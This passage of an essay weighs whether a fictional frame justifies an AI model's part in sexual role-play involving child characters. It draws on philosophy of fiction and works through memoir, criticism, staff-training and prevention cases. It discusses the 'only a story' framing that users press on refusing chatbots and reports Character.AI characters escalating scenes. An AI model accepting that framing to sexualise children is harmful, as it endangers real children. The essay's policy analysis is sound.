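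The approaches differ more over a survivor's request for help with a memoir. In the chapter she is writing, she is 15 and tells a teacher that an adult has been abusing her. The chapter would almost certainly be lawful in all five places, so a company that permits whatever is lawful would help her. A company that follows the strictest law might refuse, because the New South Wales definition covers descriptions of abused children and the company can't be sure how a court would judge the chapter. A company that follows the reasons behind the law would help her, because the chapter is about abuse and doesn't present her for anyone's arousal.

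## Whether a fictional frame can justify a model taking part

When a chatbot refuses to write a sexual scene with a 15-year-old character, the user can reply that it was only a story. Novelists have often defended books about murder and rape in this way, usually with good reason. Applied to a chatbot, the argument has four premises:

1. No real child is involved in the scene.
2. Depicting an act is not the same as endorsing it.
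3. Human authors may write about the sexual abuse of children.
4. A model in a role-play is only the user's co-author or tool.

The conclusion is that a model may help to write any scene that the user understands as fiction.

The first premise, that there is no real victim, is true if the character is wholly invented. But it doesn't answer the objection that such scenes degrade children in general, because that objection doesn't depend on there being a real victim.

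The third premise is true of abuse as a subject, as in Yvan Godbout's horror novel and survivors' memoirs. Thomas Arthur's website, however, sold erotic stories about abuse. Authors' freedom to write about abuse doesn't show that they may sexualise children, let alone that a company must help them. The other two premises depend on what people are doing when they make something up together.

### What make-believe changes and what stays real

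In 1990 the philosopher Kendall Walton explained fiction by comparing it to children's games. A boy who pushes a toy truck across the floor makes it true in his game that he is driving. Walton calls the truck a prop, a real object that determines what the players are supposed to imagine. The philosopher Sedivy, summarising Walton's theory, writes that people who join such a game also imagine things about themselves "from the inside". The props determine what is true in the game, whatever anyone chooses to imagine.

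The text of a role-play mainly determines what the scene depicts. If the text presents a character as a child, the scene depicts a child, even if the user privately pictures an adult.

A fictional frame changes what the sentences mean. A user who writes an abuser's lines isn't confessing to a crime or planning one, just as an actor who plays Macbeth isn't confessing to murder. A company that ignored this might report people who had only written a villain's lines.

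But the frame doesn't make everything about the role-play fictional. The text is real, and the user can save it, post it or show it to a child. The user's age and history are also real, as is any arousal they seek from the scene.

Walton's account of emotion might seem to cast doubt on this last point. As OnFiction (2009), a website about the psychology of fiction, explains, he held that a cinema audience doesn't feel real fear, because real fear would make people run out. Perhaps a user likewise feels only make-believe desire. *Imagination, Fantasy, and Sexual Desire* (Todd, 2012) defends a similar view of visual pornography, arguing that it engages states that resemble desires but are not real ones.

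However, Liao and Protasi (2013) point out in *The Fictional Character of Pornography* that sexual desire differs from other appetites because representations can satisfy it, whereas a picture of a cake can't satisfy hunger. Todd may be right that enjoying a scene doesn't require a real desire for what it shows, which limits what anyone can infer about the user, but the arousal is still real.

The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks that even ordinary conversation with a chatbot is make-believe, because people treat software as if it were a speaker. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) explains the distinction he borrows from Walton. A child who climbs on a sofa and calls it a fire engine cares about the imaginary fire engine. When a friend points out Orion's belt, the imaginary belt helps you find real stars. Mallory thinks talking to a chatbot is more like using Orion's belt. *Chatting with Bots* (2024)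 objects that his view fails to recognise how an advanced chatbot differs from a calculator.

If Mallory is right, every exchange with a chatbot is partly fiction, even one about tax law, so being fictional isn't enough to make a reply acceptable. For example, a story that includes somebody's real home address still reveals the address.

### Depicting and endorsing

The philosopher Brandon Cooke has argued that it is never wrong to imagine something immoral in response to fiction, because doing so doesn't endorse it. Bartel and Cremaldi (2017), in *'It's Just a Story'*, reply that people sometimes use pornography to try out a desire. Some of them cultivate an immoral desire this way, which Bartel and Cremaldi consider wrong even if nobody endorses the act.

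Their example is rape-fantasy pornography, and they don't claim that every user does this. They also assume that a desire can be wrong in itself. That is doubtful for an attraction the person didn't choose, though deliberately feeding it is a choice. So the second premise is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a person can do something wrong with a fiction without endorsing what it depicts.

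Tamar Gendler's work helps explain how a story can affect its readers' moral views. Readers easily accept flying cars and talking mice, but most resist a story in which a mother is right to kill her baby because it is a girl. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Gendler (2000) argues in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* that readers are mainly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such a thing.

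The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* sets out Gendler's explanation. People who read realistic fiction import facts from the real world to fill in what the author left out. They also export things they learn from the story, such as a medical fact or a lesson about office romances. When a story presents something wrong as right, readers feel that the author wants them to export that judgement too, and they refuse. They then treat the judgement as only the narrator's opinion, which Gendler calls a "doubling of the narrator".

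Walton disagrees. He thinks readers really can't imagine such things, because they can't conceive of right and wrong depending on different facts than they do in reality. Other philosophers deny that there is any puzzle, since people's reactions vary with the story and their own values.

These disagreements matter little for role-play, because a user who wants a sexual scene with a child may feel no resistance. Resistance is therefore a poor test of whether a scene is wrong. Gendler's more useful point is that a fictional frame doesn't separate a story from the reader's real attitudes. Nobody has tested whether users of sexual role-play actually carry anything from it into real life.

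Her account also suggests a difference between a novel and a role-play. Readers can reject a narrator's claim that a child was willing, and a good author may write the book so that they do. In a role-play, the user and the model write the narration together. If the user wants the child portrayed as willing and the model complies, there is no separate author to signal disapproval.

Liao and Protasi give the argument from fiction some support. They argue that viewers of mainstream pornography are generally meant to respond as they would to real people, whereas viewers of many fetish genres aren't meant to carry any attitude back into life. A role-play set in a plainly unreal world might likewise leave a user's attitudes to real children unchanged. But they add that a work that changes nobody's attitudes may still be harmful in itself, in the way hate speech is. The objection about degrading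 children is of this kind, so it applies even if users' attitudes don't change.

### A novelist, an actor and a model

The argument's fourth premise borrows the freedom of human artists, whose work differs from a model's in several ways:

| | Novelist | Stage actor | Model in a role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the work takes shape | Before anyone buys it | Mostly in the script and rehearsals | During the exchange |
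| Who decides what comes next | The author | The playwright and director | The user and the model in turn |
| Who else sees it | Editors, readers and critics | The cast and an audience | Usually nobody |

In a finished novel, later events can give an abusive scene its meaning, such as when the child tells someone, the abuser lies, and the reader sees the damage. Critics and courts can then judge the scene as part of the whole book. In a role-play, the user can stop before any consequences appear, or ask for the same scene again without the parts they didn't want. The resulting replies follow one person's wishes more closely than a novel can, because a novelist doesn't know who will read the book or what they want from it.

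The comparison with an actor seems closer, since both the actor and the model speak as somebody else. A person who plays an abuser on stage isn't an abuser. OnFiction quotes the philosopher Wilshire's objection that even calling acting a pretence is misleading. But a stage actor performs a work that other people wrote for an audience. A model in a sexual role-play is more like an actor whom one spectator pays to perform in private whatever sexual scene he asks for. Few people would think that performance acceptable just because the actor stayed in character.

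The model may be a co-author or a tool, but neither description justifies its part in the scene. Co-authors can refuse a passage, and readers may fairly criticise them for what they contribute. If the model is a tool, the blame falls instead on the people who make and use it. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot doesn't act for itself and that "it is role-play all the way down", which is a good reason not to attribute bad motives to the model. But they also say that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once role-play has real effects.

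A model also contributes far more to a story than a pen does. *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, found that some users complained of characters who made a role-play more sexual or violent than they wanted, though many others wanted more. Users disagreed about whether to blame the company, the character's creator or the person chatting. The researchers read Reddit posts and character descriptions, not the conversations, so they couldn't check who had escalated a scene. Still, a user who complains that a character went too far hasn't chosen everything in the scene.

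### The reply that interactive fiction is art

Defenders of role-play can object that this comparison favours older art forms. Improvised theatre has no finished text, and friends playing *Dungeons & Dragons* have no audience. People also wrote stories together on internet forums long before chatbots could take part. If these activities can be art, being private and unfinished doesn't stop a role-play from being art.

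This is a fair objection. *Videogames as Self-involving Interactive Fictions* groups videogames with tabletop role-playing, some interactive plays and perhaps books that let readers choose what happens. It tentatively suggests that these may form a kind of art with its own standards. A long chatbot story with memorable characters could deserve the same respect.

The same paper, however, describes a feature of interactive fiction that weakens the comparison with novels. Walton separates what is true in a work from what is true only in the game that each audience member plays with it. First Person Scholar's *Mimesis as Make-believe* explains that a spectator joins such a game just by saying that Hamlet killed Polonius. The spectator may also imagine hearing Hamlet's speeches, but is not a character in the play. A player who makes her character attack a king, by contrast, makes it true in that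 session's story that she attacked him. This is why players naturally say "I defeated the dragon", while television viewers don't say "I won" when the hero wins.

On this view, a user who plays the adult in a sexual scene with a child is, within the story, the abuser, a role that readers of a novel about abuse don't have. The paper uses this difference to explain why violent games alarm people more than violent songs do, but doesn't claim the alarm is justified. Other philosophers think a game character is only the player's proxy. So the user's part in the story doesn't prove the scene is wrong, but it does mean a defence of reading or writing novels can't simply be transferred to role-play.

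Calling something art also doesn't settle whether a company should produce it. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised that a work can be both art and pornography. An interactive story can deal with abuse without sexualising a child, so a company can refuse to produce sexualised depictions of children and still allow nearly everything else the art form can do.

### What the model cannot know

An editor working with a novelist on a book about abuse usually knows who the novelist is, sees the manuscript develop over months and can ask what a scene is for. A model has only the conversation and perhaps some account information, so it can't check several facts that affect whether a scene harms anyone.

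Whether a fictional frame can justify a model taking part depends partly on the user's age. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* cites an estimate that 72% of American teenagers used an AI companion in April and May 2025. If the user is 15, the scene involves a real child, whoever the characters are.

The model also can't tell whether a character stands for a real child. A first name, a school and a habit of losing her gloves could be invented, or they could describe a child the user knows. Sometimes the link to a real child is direct. OpenAI reports that some users uploaded real abuse material as part of a supposedly fictional role-play. Others asked its model for detailed descriptions of such material. The model therefore often can't verify the first premise of the argument from fiction, that no real child is involved.

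Purpose is just as hard to establish. A novelist, a curious teenager, a man seeking arousal and a man rehearsing an approach to a child could all send the same request. A user's explanation may be honest, but the model cannot verify it.

This argument need not stop a model from helping with murder mysteries, which companies rightly allow even though the model can't know whether a user is planning a murder. A murder mystery rarely satisfies a desire to kill, and with sexual scenes, wrongly complying can do far more harm than wrongly declining. An honest writer whose request is wrongly declined loses the model's help with one passage, but a model that wrongly complies may have sexualised a child whom the user knows, or sent sexual content to a child.

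Uncertainty about users doesn't justify suspecting everyone who writes about abuse, but a company should still check what it can. The Character.AI researchers reported a character described as a paedophile, and it was still available several months later.

How much a refusal costs depends on whether honest work needs sexualised content. In the cases that follow, it seldom does.

### Memoir, criticism and novels about abuse

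A survivor writing a memoir may need to say exactly what an adult did to her. Pangilinan (2019), in *Child Pornography and the Fictional and Non-Fictional Portrayal of Child Sexual Abuse*, examined when such an account would be a crime under Philippine law at the time, which covered writing. He argued that it is lawful to state that a rape took place, but not to describe the act explicitly, including how the abuser enjoyed it. He thought neither the author's good intentions nor the victim's consent to tell the story changes this.

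Pangilinan is right that good intentions don't guarantee a harmless text, and that some details don't help show that abuse occurred. But his test treats a survivor's account much like material written for arousal whenever both are explicit. A survivor may include a detail because people didn't believe her or because she can't otherwise convey her fear.

A model can help her put events in order, explain how the man gained her family's trust, describe her fear and write the conversation in which she finally told a teacher. It can also state plainly and factually what he did. It should leave out detail that sexualizes the child. If she wants more explicit sentences, she can write them herself.

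The survivor loses some help with the hardest page in her book. That loss matters, although she has first-hand knowledge of what happened that the model lacks. An abrupt refusal may leave her feeling unheard again, so the model should explain the limit briefly and carry on with the chapter.

Criticism of *Lolita* needs even less. In Nabokov's novel, an abuser narrates his crimes as a love story. A model can discuss how the narrator's elegant prose distracts readers from the girl's misery, where her own words contradict him, and why some readers have believed him. Gendler's idea of the doubled narrator helps here because the novel depends on readers noticing the gap between what he says and what is true.

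None of this requires new sexual writing about the girl. A student who wanted to imitate the narrator could have the model write a passage showing the narrator's vanity, excuses and self-pity. The student would lose only an imitation of the sexual passages, which an essay doesn't need.

Pangilinan also argues that a broad law would not threaten existing books like this, because their authors wrote and distributed them before it took effect. That protects Nabokov but not a novelist who writes a comparable book today. A rule that allows work about abuse but excludes sexualised content gives that novelist more freedom.

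A novel in which the abuse happens off the page is the easiest case. The model can write every scene the book needs, including the unease beforehand, the closed door, the silence at breakfast and the trial years later. It still has to avoid sexualising the child in those scenes. A passage can do that by dwelling on her body, even if nothing happens to her.

An author who wants to depict the assault explicitly, as Godbout did, can't get the model's full help. The model can help with almost all of such a novel and can make it clear that the assault happened and was terrible, but it can't supply sexual detail, even though some of these authors will have good artistic reasons for wanting it. The risk that other people are using a novel as a pretext makes the limit defensible, but a company should admit that it also restricts legitimate literary work.

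### Training for staff and help for people who fear offending

Teachers and social workers have to know how to respond when a child starts to tell them about abuse. To help them train, a model could play a frightened child who says a little, changes the subject and asks the adult not to tell anyone. The trainee could practise asking open questions, avoiding promises of secrecy and writing down the child's own words. The character can say that someone hurt or touched her without describing it sexually.

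Here the fictional frame does justify the model taking part, because it lets trainees make mistakes without hurting a real child. So a company doesn't need to forbid its model from playing children, even children who have been abused.

Some specialists, such as investigators and people who build detection software, may have to work with real or realistic abuse material. A public chatbot can't check a stranger's credentials, so it is better for somebody to vet the organisation first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes an example. In November 2026, OpenAI offered vetted organisations a free image classifier, which helps specialists find abuse material without giving them more of it. SafetyKit, an early tester, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

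A person who is attracted to children and afraid of acting on it also needs help, and may tell a chatbot before telling anyone else. The model can take the fear seriously, ask whether any child is in danger now, and help the person avoid being alone with children. It can also explain what a specialist therapist does and help the person prepare for a first call to a confidential helpline. None of these conversations requires a sexual story, and a model that offered one as treatment would be experimenting on someone it can't assess or follow up with.

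OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT now shows a warning to users who try to find abuse material. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI took advice from groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

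Keeping support available is sensible, because a person who has just lost access may be more distressed than before. But the warning is meant for users who try to find material, and a user who only admits to being afraid hasn't done that. Treating the admission as a violation would teach people to hide their fear.

Refusing to write sexual fiction may cost this group something if the substitution claim is true, but nobody knows whether it is.

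### Adults who role-play as younger

Liao and Protasi describe a long-married couple who pretend to be Romeo and Juliet to revive their sex life. Each imagines being young and inexperienced again, as in a first love affair, but remains attracted to the adult they married. Nothing about this seems wrong, because both are adults who know each other and either can stop at any moment.

If a chatbot replaces the partner, no second adult has agreed to the role-play. The text may also present a nominally adult character as a child, as in Mastrosa's novel.

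A model can still talk with adults about consent, embarrassment or how to raise a fantasy with a partner. Where the service allows erotica, the model can write about adults who are nervous about meeting again after many years. It should decline to voice a childlike character in a sexual scene, even if the story calls the character an adult.

This limit affects some people who have done nothing wrong. The objection about degrading children is weaker here than in the other cases, because an adult who openly plays a younger part isn't a child even within the story. The main reason to refuse is that it is hard for a model to keep it clear that the character is an adult when the text describes her as a child. A company could reasonably relax the rule for brief or plainly comic pretence, such as a joke about being back at school, if its model could recognise when the pretence had taken over the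 scene.
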